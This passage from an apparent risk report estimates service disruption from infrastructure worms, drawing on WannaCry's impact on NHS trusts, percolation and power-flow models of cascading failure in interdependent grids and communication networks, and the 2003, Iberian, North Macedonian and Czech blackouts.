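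The share of infected sites that lose service depends on which service the estimate covers. All 34 trusts infected by WannaCry had some disruption, but only five of the 25 with acute hospitals diverted emergencies. That is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 41% because the sample is so small. The interval applies only if the next worm resembles WannaCry. Published cases also lean towards serious disruption, because an infection that stops nothing is unlikely to prompt an inquiry. The National Audit Office reported that NHS England and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, identified 21 more trusts whose computers had tried to contact WannaCry's kill-switch address but had not been locked. Some of these trusts may have been infected without losing any service.

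**Manual fallback.** Losses ranged from 6% of output to nearly all of it, and the type of work explains much of the difference. Doctors can examine a patient with a paper chart, but a few experienced workers cannot run 5,500 miles of pipeline by hand. A figure from one sector should therefore not be used to estimate losses in another. Fallback may also get worse over time, as staff tire and paper records pile up. English trusts later had to enter those records into their computers, and because the attack lasted only a week, it doesn't show how well they would have managed for a month.

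**Recovery time.** Recovery times range from five hours to five weeks, a factor of nearly 170 and a wider range than for any other quantity in the formula. Part of this variation is predictable, since restarting a machine takes hours while rebuilding thousands from backups takes days or weeks. Recovery times from WannaCry may also be too optimistic for AI worms, because a researcher had stopped WannaCry by the first evening, and staff facing a worm that can try other ways in would have to check more before reconnecting anything.

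The same uncertainty affects estimates that skip these steps and use a cost per infected host. Dividing Halstead and Righetti's damage figures by the usual infection counts gives an average cost of about $4,300 per host for WannaCry and about $15,000 for NotPetya. They also estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage. That would mean about 23 million infected hosts at WannaCry's average cost, but fewer than seven million at NotPetya's.

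Dependence on shared suppliers is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a site's own inventory may not show which other organisations it relies on. The figure of 1.4 disrupted trusts per infected trust in England cannot serve as a general multiplier, because it combines precautionary shutdowns with the loss of shared systems. Earlier central advice might have prevented some of the shutdowns, but it would not have restored access to records held by an infected organisation. The National Audit Office found that the health department did not know how many organisations had lost access to records in this way.

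## Modelling collapse when two networks need each other

When a worm stops some of the computers that control a power grid, the number of other services that fail depends on how the grid and its control network rely on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) proposed the model that most later work builds on. This percolation model counts a node as working only if it stays connected to the giant component, the one cluster that holds a sizeable share of a large network's nodes. In the model, two networks that would each break up gradually on their own can collapse together all at once.

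### The rules

Networks A and B have the same number of nodes, and the links inside each network are random. Every node in A has one partner in B, also chosen at random, and neither partner works without the other.

1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, leaving a share p. The partners of the failed nodes fail too.
2. Some of the surviving nodes in A have lost their path to A's giant component. They fail, and so do their partners in B.
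3. These losses cut other nodes in B off from B's giant component. Those nodes fail, and so do their partners in A.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing changes.

Failures keep passing back and forth between the two networks because their links differ. A group of neighbouring nodes in A has partners scattered across B, so losing that group disables nodes throughout B.

### The equations for random networks

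Suppose both networks are Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link, and let k be the average degree, meaning the average number of links per node. Let M be the share of all nodes still working at the end. A node then has kM links to working nodes on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−kM). In a single network, a node works if it survived the initial failure and has at least one link to a working node:

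M = p (1 − e^(−kM))

In a pair of networks, the node's partner also needs such a link in its own network, so the bracket appears twice:

M = p (1 − e^(−kM))²

M = 0 always solves both equations. A single network also has a solution above zero whenever p is greater than 1/k. To find the threshold for the pair, rearrange the second equation to give p for each value of M, and look for the lowest p. Writing f for e^(−kM), the minimum occurs where

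f = e^(−(1 − f)/(2f))

which gives f = 0.28467. The critical share of survivors is then 1/(2kf(1 − f)), or 2.4554/k, and the share still working at that point is 1.2564/k. The preprint's abstract gives the first constant as 2.445, which is a misprint.

With an average degree of 4, a single network keeps a giant component until only 25% of its nodes survive. The pair collapses when about 61% survive, and the working share drops from about 31% to zero. At an average degree of 3, losing 18% of the nodes brings down the pair, compared with 39% at a degree of 4. Below an average degree of 2.4554, the pair has no giant component even before anything fails.

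### Why the collapse is abrupt

The next table applies the two equations to networks with an average degree of 4. It shows how many nodes must survive the initial failure for a given share to be working at the end.

| Share working at the end | Survivors needed, single network | Survivors needed, pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 63% |
| 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 20% | 36% | 66% |
| 10% | 30% | 92% |
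| 5% | 28% | More than 100% |

In the single network, a smaller working cluster always needs fewer survivors, so the cluster can shrink smoothly to nothing as p falls to 25%. In the pair, the share of survivors needed falls to 61% as the cluster gets smaller, then rises again. When M is small, halving it halves the chance that a node has a working neighbour, but cuts the chance that both partners have one to about a quarter of what it was. A small cluster therefore can't sustain itself. Where the same p allows two cluster sizes, the cascade stops at the larger one, because it starts with more working nodes than either size.

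The steps of a cascade show the same thing. Each network here has 10,000 nodes and an average degree of 4. The figures come from the model's equations and are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Stage | Network that breaks up | Still working if 7,000 nodes survive at first | Still working if 6,000 survive at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6,480 | 5,270 |
| 2 | B | 5,850 | 4,340 |
| 3 | A | 5,670 | 3,910 |
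| 4 | B | 5,610 | 3,640 |
| 8 | B | 5,580 | 2,980 |
| 12 | B | 5,580 | 2,210 |
| 14 | B | 5,580 | 1,140 |
| 15 | A | 5,580 | 0 |

Without B, network A would have stopped losing nodes after stage 1. Because of the coupling, A loses about 900 more nodes if it starts with 7,000 survivors, and all its remaining nodes if it starts with 6,000.

In the second case, losses per stage shrink from 930 nodes at stage 2 to about 140 at stage 8, then grow until nothing is left. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) explains this slow middle phase by the number of further failures that each failure causes. That number starts below 1 because both networks still have plenty of alternative paths. As they lose nodes, it rises to about 1, and losses stay roughly level for a while. If the cascade continues past this phase,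 the number rises above 1 and the networks collapse.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these cascades with epidemics. An outbreak slows as susceptible hosts run out, but each failed node does more damage as a cascade grows, because the remaining nodes have fewer links left to lose.

### More stages near the threshold

The closer the initial damage is to the threshold, the longer the losses stay level. Just below the threshold, the number of stages is proportional to 1/√(p_c − p), where p is the share that survives the initial damage and p_c is its critical value. Cutting the gap between p and p_c to a quarter therefore roughly doubles the number of stages.

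Buldyrev and colleagues found that the number of stages at the threshold grows as N^(1/4), where N is the number of nodes, while Zhou and colleagues found N^(1/3). Both results can be right because the two groups measured at different points. Every finite random network has its own threshold, slightly above or below the theoretical one. Zhou and colleagues located the threshold of each simulated network by removing nodes one at a time, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues used the theoretical value for all of them.

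Chance matters most in this range. In simulations by Buldyrev and colleagues with 128,000 nodes per network, some runs near the threshold kept a giant component and others lost it completely. Averaging such runs can mislead. If half end with 31% of the nodes working and half with none, the average is about 16%, which matches no actual outcome. The range of p in which both outcomes occur narrows in proportion to 1/√N, so it is wider for a regional utility than for a very large network. Dilmoney and colleagues calculated that, for networks already at the threshold, the chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by N. A network 1,000 times larger therefore needs only ten times as many failures for the same chance.

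### Why hubs stop helping

A single heavy-tailed network resists random failure well, because most failures hit poorly connected nodes and its few large hubs hold the rest together. The model gives the opposite result for two randomly coupled networks. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs with an average degree of 4 and found that pairs with more widely varying degrees could withstand less damage.

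One reason is that a hub with 100 links may have a partner with only one. If the node at the other end of that link fails, the partner loses its connection and the hub fails too. The other reason is that, for a given average degree, a network with larger hubs must also have more nodes with very few links, and those are the easiest to cut off.

Random pairing is a strong assumption, since a major control centre is more likely to draw power from a major substation than from a minor one. In *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes*, Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich (2010) studied the opposite extreme, in which partners always have the same number of links. In that case, hubs again make the networks more resistant to collapse. The figures below are for an average degree of 3, and the figure for random pairing in the Erdős–Rényi network is 2.4554/3.

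| Network | Critical share of survivors, random partners | Critical share of survivors, partners with equal degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has exactly three links | 76% | 76% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 82% | 65% |
| Heavy-tailed | Not given | About 35% |

The two Erdős–Rényi networks can take more damage with matched partners, but they still collapse abruptly. The collapse becomes gradual only when the spread of degrees is extreme.

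### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Some nodes can work without a partner. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review with the same title as the original paper, give the example of servers with emergency power supplies. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, added this to the model by letting only a share q_A of the nodes in A depend on B, and a share q_B of the nodes in B depend on A. They found that the collapse changes from abrupt to gradual when the coupling is weak enough. In a gradual collapse, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but the share of working nodes approaches zero smoothly as the initial damage increases.

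How weak the coupling must be for a gradual collapse depends on how the networks are arranged. If every node in B depends on A, and the initial damage is in A, the collapse is gradual only when less than about 21% of A depends on B. With an average degree of 4 and coupling at that limit, B's giant component disappears when the initial damage leaves 46% of A's nodes. About 20% of A's nodes are still working at that point, so the two networks no longer collapse together.

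Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, studied a symmetric version in which the same share q of each network depends on the other, and random damage hits both. The critical share is

q_c = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k

which is 50% at an average degree of 4. Their equations give the following results for that degree.

| Share of each network that depends on the other | Survivors in each network at the point of collapse | Working share lost at once |
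|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | None |
| 25% | 33% | None |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 75% | 68% | 20% |
| 100% | 78% | 31% |

The last row agrees with the original threshold of 61%. Damage hits both networks independently, so the probability that two partners both survive is 0.78 × 0.78, or 0.61.

Reducing the share of dependent nodes from 100% to 75% raises the tolerable damage from 22% to 32% of the nodes, although the collapse is still abrupt. An abrupt collapse can take at least as much damage to trigger as a gradual one in a different network, so an estimate should give both the threshold and the type of collapse. Making well-connected nodes independent helps more than doing the same for an equal number of nodes chosen at random.

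### When partners are similar or close together

Two networks behave like a single network if they have identical links and each node is partnered with its counterpart in the other network. A failure in one then cuts off the same nodes in the other, so no new damage spreads back to the first. *Percolation of Interdependent Networks with Inter-similarity* (2013) describes this limiting case and predicts that a pair becomes more robust as it gains common links, meaning links between two nodes whose partners are also linked. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) found that the collapse is gradual when shared links outweigh unshared ones. In this model, a telephone network whose cables follow the power lines would therefore be less prone to sudden collapse than one with an unrelated layout.

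Parshani, Rozenblat and colleagues (2010), in *Inter-similarity between coupled networks*, tested the effect on maps of the world's ports and airports. They merged the sites by location into 992 port-airport pairs and assumed that the port and airport in each pair depended on each other. Well-connected ports tended to have well-connected airports, though the correlation was only 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Even so, the two networks withstood more random failures than they did when ports and airports were paired at random. The links came from real traffic, but the dependence was an assumption based on shared local prosperity, so the result is weak evidence about whether closing an airport would stop a port.

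Geography can also make a pair more fragile. Bashan and colleagues modelled two square grids, in which each node links only to its four nearest neighbours, as a rough stand-in for infrastructure spread over a map. When nodes depended on randomly chosen partners at any distance, the grids collapsed abruptly at every level of dependence above zero, so there was no safe share like the 50% for random networks. This happens because a single grid already loses its giant component very steeply near its threshold, and even a little feedback makes that loss abrupt.

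That result changes when partners are close together. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) limited the distance between partners on two fully dependent grids.

| Greatest distance between partners | Critical share of survivors | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Same location | 59% | Gradual |
| About 8 grid steps | 74% | Changes from gradual to abrupt |
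| Unlimited | 68% | Abrupt |

The networks are most fragile when the maximum distance between partner nodes is intermediate. Random damage leaves holes in a network, and the partners of the nodes inside a hole then fail too. If the maximum distance is very short, most of those partners lie in the part already lost. If it is very long, their failures are spread too thinly to do much harm in any one place. At intermediate distances, the partners lie just beyond the edge of the hole, so the hole grows and can spread across the whole map.

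These results help settle an early dispute. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) argued that coupling does not generally make a collapse more abrupt, especially in networks with mostly local links, which many real networks resemble. Li and colleagues also found a gradual collapse when partners share a location. But Valdez and colleagues describe models in which the collapse is abrupt even with partners at the same location, if the links within each network are long enough. Long links can carry a failure far whether they are within a network or between networks.

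Concentrated damage can be worse than the same amount of random damage. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes conditions in which a hole larger than a critical radius destroys the entire system, while a smaller hole stays local. The critical radius does not depend on the size of the system, so in a large enough system a hole of that size covers a negligible share of the nodes. A threshold calculated for random failures would not account for the risk of a worm stopping every control computer in one district.

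### Evidence from the laboratory

Researchers can't switch off real infrastructure at random to test the model, but they have built a physical system that behaves similarly. Gross and colleagues describe an experiment with two layers of superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when cold enough. A material between the layers blocked electricity but conducted heat. On its own, each layer lost superconductivity gradually as the temperature rose. When heat from failed spots in one layer could warm the other, both lost it abruptly at the same temperature.

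The experiment shows that mutual dependence can produce an abrupt collapse in a real material, but not that a power grid and its control network depend on each other in the same way. Even in superconductors, some of the percolation model's results need changing. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, simulated heat that weakens as it spreads, and found the same progression from gradual to abrupt collapse as the coupling range increased. But long-range coupling could also make the system more stable, because less heat reached any one spot. In the percolation model, a dependency link has full strength at any length. That may be realistic for a control command, which either arrives or doesn't, but it is less realistic for shared supplies.

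### What the model leaves out

The model's nodes carry no electricity or data, so none can overload or run short of supply when others fail. The model also counts every cluster except the largest as failed, although grid operators can deliberately split a grid into sections that keep running. Havlin and colleagues illustrate the model with Italy's 2003 blackout, but Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, caution in a review that it cannot be applied directly to a power grid and its control system. They also describe a variant in which clusters above a minimum size keep working. If that minimum is small, the collapse is gradual even when the networks depend fully on each other, so the abrupt collapse in the original model comes partly from its rule that only the largest cluster survives.

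The model omits protection equipment that disconnects a damaged section to save the rest, and operators who switch to manual control. In the model, a node that loses its partner stops completely, but the English hospitals that lost their computers to WannaCry still admitted about 94% of their usual patients. Treating the hospitals' reliance on computers as a full dependency link would therefore overstate the loss.

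A stage has no fixed length and could last milliseconds or days. Valdez and colleagues suggest that the slow phase before a collapse offers a chance to stop it with few resources, but whether anybody could act in time depends on how long the stages last. The length of an outage also affects the share of dependent nodes. A server with a four-hour battery depends on the grid only in outages longer than four hours, so the coupling between the same two networks could be weak at first and strong later.

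Failed nodes are never repaired in the original model. Later versions repair some of them during the cascade, and Valdez and colleagues report that in one version the system recovers fully if the chance of repair is high enough. The original thresholds are therefore more relevant to failures that spread faster than people can fix them.

The model also assumes that coupling can only do harm. Operators install control networks to make a grid more reliable, and Valdez and colleagues note that stronger coupling can make the grid sturdier if a failed control unit does not stop the power station it serves. Before using these thresholds, an analyst therefore needs to know what each station does when it loses its control signal. The thresholds also refer to stopped nodes rather than infected ones.

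## Power-flow models and the test of real blackouts

The percolation model treats a power line as a link that is either present or absent. Real lines carry flow up to a limit, and when one fails, its flow moves to other lines. Power-flow models calculate where that flow goes. In some of them, connecting a grid more closely to its control network makes a large blackout less likely, which is the opposite of the main percolation result. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about what a substation does when it loses contact with its control centre.

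### How a fault spreads through a grid

Electricity takes every available path from a generator to its customers, and more of it flows along the paths that oppose it least. In an invented example, a power station sends 400 megawatts (MW) to a city over three routes. Protection equipment disconnects any route that carries more than its limit.

| Situation | North (limit 250) | Middle (limit 180) | South (limit 250) | City receives |
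|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| North fails | 0 | 200 | 200 | 400, briefly |
| Middle overloads and disconnects | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400, briefly |
| South overloads and disconnects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| North fails, operators cut demand by 40 | 0 | 180 | 180 | 360 |

The three routes could be hundreds of kilometres apart, so the second failure need not be near the first. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) describes this pattern in the 1996 blackout in the western United States, where many failures occurred in quick succession but hundreds of miles apart.

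The percolation model would not predict this cascade. After the north route fails, the city still has two connections to the power station, so the model counts it as working. The model also leaves out load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to stop a cascade. In the last row, load shedding cuts the city's supply by 10% and preserves the other 90%, but a person or device must detect the overload in time.

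Operators normally run a grid so that no single failure can overload anything else, a standard called N-1. The invented grid breaks this rule to keep the example small. On a real grid, a large cascade usually needs either a second failure before operators have adjusted to the first or a mistake about how much margin is left.

### The steps of a power-flow model

Korkali and colleagues' model is typical of those that simulate overloads. It repeats the following steps until no line is overloaded or 30 minutes of simulated time have passed.

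1. Calculate the flow on every line, starting from a state in which all flows are within their limits.
2. Remove a random set of substations.
3. If the grid has split into separate sections, balance supply and demand in each one. Generators first adjust by up to 5% of their capacity. If that is not enough, the model sheds load or disconnects generators.
4. Recalculate the flows.
5. Let the control centre collect measurements and send commands, wherever it still has a working connection.
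6. Remove the most overloaded line or transformer and go back to step 3.

The flow calculation usually takes a simplified form that engineers call the DC (direct current) model, although the grid itself carries alternating current (AC). In the DC model, the power on a line between points 1 and 2 is

P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where θ is the phase angle, meaning how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of a common reference, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The city's three routes start and end at the same two points, so the angle difference is the same for all of them. The north route has half the reactance of the others and carries twice as much power. When it fails, the angle difference has to double before the remaining two routes can carry the full 400 MW.

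For a line with negligible resistance, the fuller AC equation is

P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends as a share of their normal level. The DC model sets both voltages to 1 and replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. That overstates the flow by about 5% at an angle difference of 30 degrees, and by 21% at 60 degrees. The AC equation also has a maximum, because a sine can't exceed 1. If the voltage at both ends drops to 90%, that maximum falls to 81% of its normal value. The DC equation has no maximum, so it will always find a way to deliver power that a weakened AC grid could not carry.

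The DC model also leaves out reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work but helps set the voltage. In an earlier version (2014) of *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues call the assumption of zero reactive power "not a particularly good" one and add that the DC model becomes especially inaccurate in very large cascades. So they mainly measured how often the grid still met at least half of demand, rather than the average amount it met.

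*Spatio-Temporal Failure Propagation in Cyber-Physical Power Systems* (Boyaci, Narimani and colleagues, 2022) uses the full AC equations instead of the DC approximation. Citing an earlier comparison of the two, it warns that DC simulations of large networks tend to leave too many components in service at the end of a cascade, because they cannot reproduce a collapse in voltage. This simplification alone therefore makes a DC-based estimate of disruption more likely to be too low than too high.

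Both kinds of model include automatic load shedding. When demand in a section of grid exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls. Relays (automatic switches) at substations detect the fall and disconnect blocks of customers. They act on local measurements, so they need no communication network. In Boyaci and colleagues' model, each section reduces its demand in steps of 5% until the equations have a solution. Neither kind of model includes cases where the frequency collapses even though the relays act in time, which has happened on real grids.

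### Where more communication made the grid safer

Korkali and colleagues ran two experiments on a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers. They also tested four artificial networks of the same size: a square grid, an Erdős–Rényi network, one whose nodes all had the same number of links, and a heavy-tailed one. For each setting they simulated 1,000 random sets of initial failures.

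In their first experiment, Korkali and colleagues tested five networks individually, comparing the power-flow model with a contagion model in which a node fails once too many of its neighbours have failed. The two models ranked the networks almost identically, with the square grid and the Polish grid the most vulnerable and the heavy-tailed network the most robust. But the power-flow model made the Polish grid look much more fragile than the contagion model did. It also gave a gradual decline as the initial damage increased, whereas the contagion model gave a sharp drop. Korkali and colleagues suggest that the gradual curve may be an average of many abrupt collapses at different points, so it doesn't show that any particular blackout would develop gradually.

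In the second experiment, Korkali and colleagues added a communication network. The cables that control a grid tend to follow its geography, so the researchers copied the grid and randomly moved 10% of the links. They connected a share q of the grid's nodes, called the degree of coupling, to the corresponding communication nodes. They then removed 5% of the grid's nodes at random and compared the percolation model with three versions of the power-flow model.

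In the "Ideal" version, communication nodes never lose power. Once a minute, the control centre collects measurements from every connected node and calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would remove the overloads. In the "Intermediate" version, communication nodes have imperfect batteries. If a substation has shed half its load, its communication node has a 50% chance of failing, and nodes beyond it may also lose contact with the control centre. A substation that loses contact keeps running under local control. In the "Vulnerable" version, a substation's generators and customers are cut off as soon as its communication node fails.

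| Model | As coupling increases from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Percolation | Large collapses become more likely |
| Power flow, Vulnerable | Large blackouts become more likely |
| Power flow, Intermediate | Large blackouts become less likely |
| Power flow, Ideal | Large blackouts become less likely |

As coupling increased, robustness either only rose or only fell, so the best level of coupling was always either none or the maximum. With full coupling, the Intermediate version was also more robust than an uncontrolled grid on all five networks. The 2014 paper describes the harm from coupling in the Vulnerable version as only slight when measured by the average share of demand still served.

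Coupling helps because a control centre that can detect an overload on the middle route can order a small cut before the route disconnects. The same action saved most of the city's supply in the invented example. The percolation model doesn't include this action, so coupling can't help in that model.

These results assume a control centre that finds the best possible response every minute and has it carried out immediately. Real operators would be slower and make mistakes, so the results probably overstate the benefit. The finding that the control centre helps at all is more believable for cascades that take many minutes than for those that take seconds, because a control centre that acts once a minute cannot stop a collapse that is over in 30 seconds.

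### Why another detailed model found larger cascades

Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues also replaced the percolation model with a more detailed one in *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (2015), two years before the final version of that paper. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that simpler models severely underestimate cascades.

In their model, power stations generate electricity, transmission substations pass it on and distribution substations deliver it. Communication nodes are either control centres or relays. A substation works only if it has a path to a working generator, access to a working relay, and a path from that relay to a control centre. The model has no batteries, so a communication node works only if a distribution substation supplies it with power.

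In artificial networks with 1,000 power nodes and 1,000 communication nodes, the random failure of as few as 2.5% of the nodes could cause a total blackout. The percolation model gave much smaller cascades for the same damage, as did a "small clusters" model, which counts any cluster above a chosen size as working. The small clusters model left out the relays that connect substations to their control centre, and therefore the failures that passed through them.

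Sturaro and colleagues then used maps of Minnesota's power grid and fibre-optic network, and assumed that each node depended on the nearest suitable node in the other network. These networks were more robust than the artificial ones, because failures tended to stay in one area. The difference is probably due more to the random dependency links in the artificial networks than to anything specific to Minnesota, and it suggests that the 2.5% figure should not be applied to a real grid.

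The percolation model, one of the paper's two simpler models, by contrast greatly overestimated cascades on these more realistic maps. It requires every node to have exactly one partner, but there were 1,091 power nodes and only 682 communication nodes, so at least 409 power nodes had none. Most nodes failed before any damage had spread. The paper's results therefore don't support the general claim that simpler models underestimate cascades.

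The word "underestimate" also needs care because Sturaro and colleagues compared models with one another, not with real blackouts. A simpler model's estimate is too low only if theirs is right. They acknowledge that their own model may be too optimistic in one respect, since it checks for a path but ignores capacity, which lets a single small generator supply any number of substations.

### Whether a substation stops or only loses remote control

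Korkali and colleagues calculate flows and Sturaro and colleagues don't, but other results suggest that this difference in physics isn't the main reason they disagree.

| Model | Electricity flows | When a substation loses communication | Can communication help? | Effect of dependence on communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation | None | It stops | No | Harmful |
| Sturaro and colleagues | None | It stops | No | Harmful |
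| Boyaci and colleagues | AC | It stops | No | Harmful |
| Korkali and colleagues, Vulnerable | DC | It stops | Yes | Harmful |
| Korkali and colleagues, Intermediate | DC | It loses remote control | Yes | Helpful |
| Korkali and colleagues, Ideal | DC | It loses remote control | Yes | Helpful |

Boyaci and colleagues use the most complete physics of the models in the table. They tested grids of 30, 118 and 300 nodes and found that adding a communication layer can speed up a cascade. But in their model a power node stops whenever its paired communication node fails, and the communication node provides no benefit while it works, so adding the layer could only harm the grid.

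The Vulnerable version is more informative because it includes both the harm and the benefit of coupling. The control centre can still stop overloads, but coupling makes the grid weaker overall. Weaker batteries may account for part of the difference from the Intermediate version, though, because one description of the Vulnerable version also has every power failure disable the local communication node.

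Suppose a control link in the invented city lets operators shed 40 MW whenever the north route fails, preventing the loss of another 360 MW. If the city's substation stops whenever the link fails, each link failure cuts off 400 MW. Assuming all outages last equally long, the link reduces the total loss only if it fails less than 90% as often as the north route. If the substation only loses remote control, a link failure cuts off no power unless the north route fails at the same time.

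Korkali and colleagues consider the Vulnerable version unrealistic because it contradicts how the industry designs its systems. Control networks generally don't run over the public internet, and nearly all of their nodes have batteries. Devices at the substation handle the most urgent protection by themselves. "Loses remote control" is therefore the better default for a transmission grid. It may not be right for every site, but an analyst can usually find out by asking the operator.

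Korkali and colleagues' simulations all begin with failures in the grid, whereas a worm would begin in the computers. If substations keep running without communication, a worm that shut down the entire control network would not cause a blackout by itself. The grid would run without central control, as it does in the simulations at zero coupling, until something else failed. The worm would make an ordinary fault more likely to grow into a large blackout, by an amount that depends on how long the control network stays down. None of these models covers a payload that sends harmful commands instead of stopping the computers.

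### Two accounts of the 2003 blackouts

Papers on coupled networks often cite the blackout of 28 September 2003 in Italy as a real case of failures passing back and forth between a power grid and its communication network. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) summarises this account from a study by Rosato and colleagues. Failures in the grid cut power to some communication switches. Substations then lost their control signals and failed, and the cascade affected 55 million people, close to Italy's whole population. Sturaro and colleagues give a similar account but put the extent at half of the country.

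The official inquiry, published in 2004 by the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes an overload cascade. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night. Shortly after 3 a.m., a heavily loaded line in Switzerland sagged too close to a tree and disconnected. Operators could not reconnect it because the phase angle between its two ends was too large. Its load moved to other lines, and 24 minutes later a second Swiss line failed in the same way. The remaining connections to Italy overloaded and disconnected within seconds. Automatic load shedding began, but several Italian power stations disconnected as the frequency fell. The country lost power about two and a half minutes after losing its connections.

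The official sequence explains how the blackout spread without any failure of the communication network. The timing also counts against the back-and-forth account, because communication equipment with even a few minutes of battery life would have outlasted the final collapse. Korkali and colleagues cite reports that communication failures hindered the restoration of power, which would have prolonged the blackout without spreading it. Italy is therefore poor evidence for an estimate that assumes strong dependency links in both directions. It is better evidence that a damaged communication network can make a blackout last longer.

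The 24 minutes between the two line failures fit Korkali and colleagues' account better. Operators in Switzerland and Italy had time to reduce the flow and spoke by telephone, but the reduction they arranged was too small and came too late. Faster and more accurate information could have prevented the second failure.

The blackout in the United States and Canada six weeks earlier is a clearer case of a computer failure contributing to a cascade. Boyaci and colleagues attribute its start largely to a failure in information and communication systems. According to the official US–Canadian investigation, a software fault had silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour that their grid was in trouble, while lines failed one after another. The grid kept running with no one correcting it, and no substation stopped because it had lost a signal. The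 Intermediate version treats lost communication in the same way.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage that was too high. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Spain's government ruled out a cyberattack, according to La Nación's *España afirma que apagón se debió a factores técnicos, no a ciberataque*.

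ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence to the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in southern Spain |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects, across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
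| 12:33:21 | All AC lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three losses add up to 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spain's demand. Losing that much generation should not have caused a total blackout by itself, but many of the generators had also been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, and other generators disconnected to protect themselves.

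Several conditions left little room for voltage to rise safely. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain's operator had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

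Power had been oscillating between regions that morning, and operators damped the oscillations in ways that reduced the load on some lines. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, so this safety measure made the later voltage problem harder to manage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that a grid with much more inertia (heavy spinning machinery that resists changes in frequency) would still have lost its connection to Europe.

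Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage. It may even have raised the voltage by reducing the load on the lines. The panel could not explain why some generators disconnected. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that some Spanish plant owners had no fault records to hand over.

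Neither family of models would have predicted this. The generators disconnected while they still had a path to the rest of the grid, so a model of connections would show no fault. A DC model sets every voltage to its normal level, so it can't represent an overvoltage. Even Boyaci and colleagues' AC model has no rule for a generator that disconnects because the voltage is too high, since it removes only overloaded lines. The collapse also took 24 seconds from the first large loss to the separation from France, too fast for a control centre that responds once a minute.

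### Two other collapses in 2025

Two smaller blackouts in the following months suggest that Iberia was not a complete exception. ENTSO-E (2026) found that North Macedonia's grid had been running above its 420-kilovolt limit before the blackout there on 18 May, and that transformers disconnected as a result. Overvoltage therefore caused two European blackouts within three weeks.

The Czech incident of 4 July was much closer to what power-flow models describe. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line out of service. A couple of minutes later, generation in one area dropped unexpectedly and other lines began to overload. When one of them disconnected, the area's last two connections also failed, leaving it isolated with far more demand than generation. Load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the area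 lost power immediately.

Korkali and colleagues' model would reproduce these events up to the isolation. It would then balance the isolated area by shedding load and keep part of it running. On the real grid, the imbalance was too large for load shedding to correct in time. A model in which every isolated section reaches a new balance will underestimate the loss in cases like this one.

### What the Iberian blackout did to telecommunications

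The blackout also provided an unusually good measurement of how much mobile networks depend on the grid. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' association GSMA, uses reports of lost service from users' phones. In Portugal, fewer than 0.1% of users normally had no service. Two hours after the power failed, more than 10% had none, and at the worst point that evening, more than a third had none, with the figure passing 60% in the hardest-hit areas. GSMA found that in Spain, small transmitters with little backup power went down within half an hour, and about 12% of the most affected operator's customers had no service after two hours.

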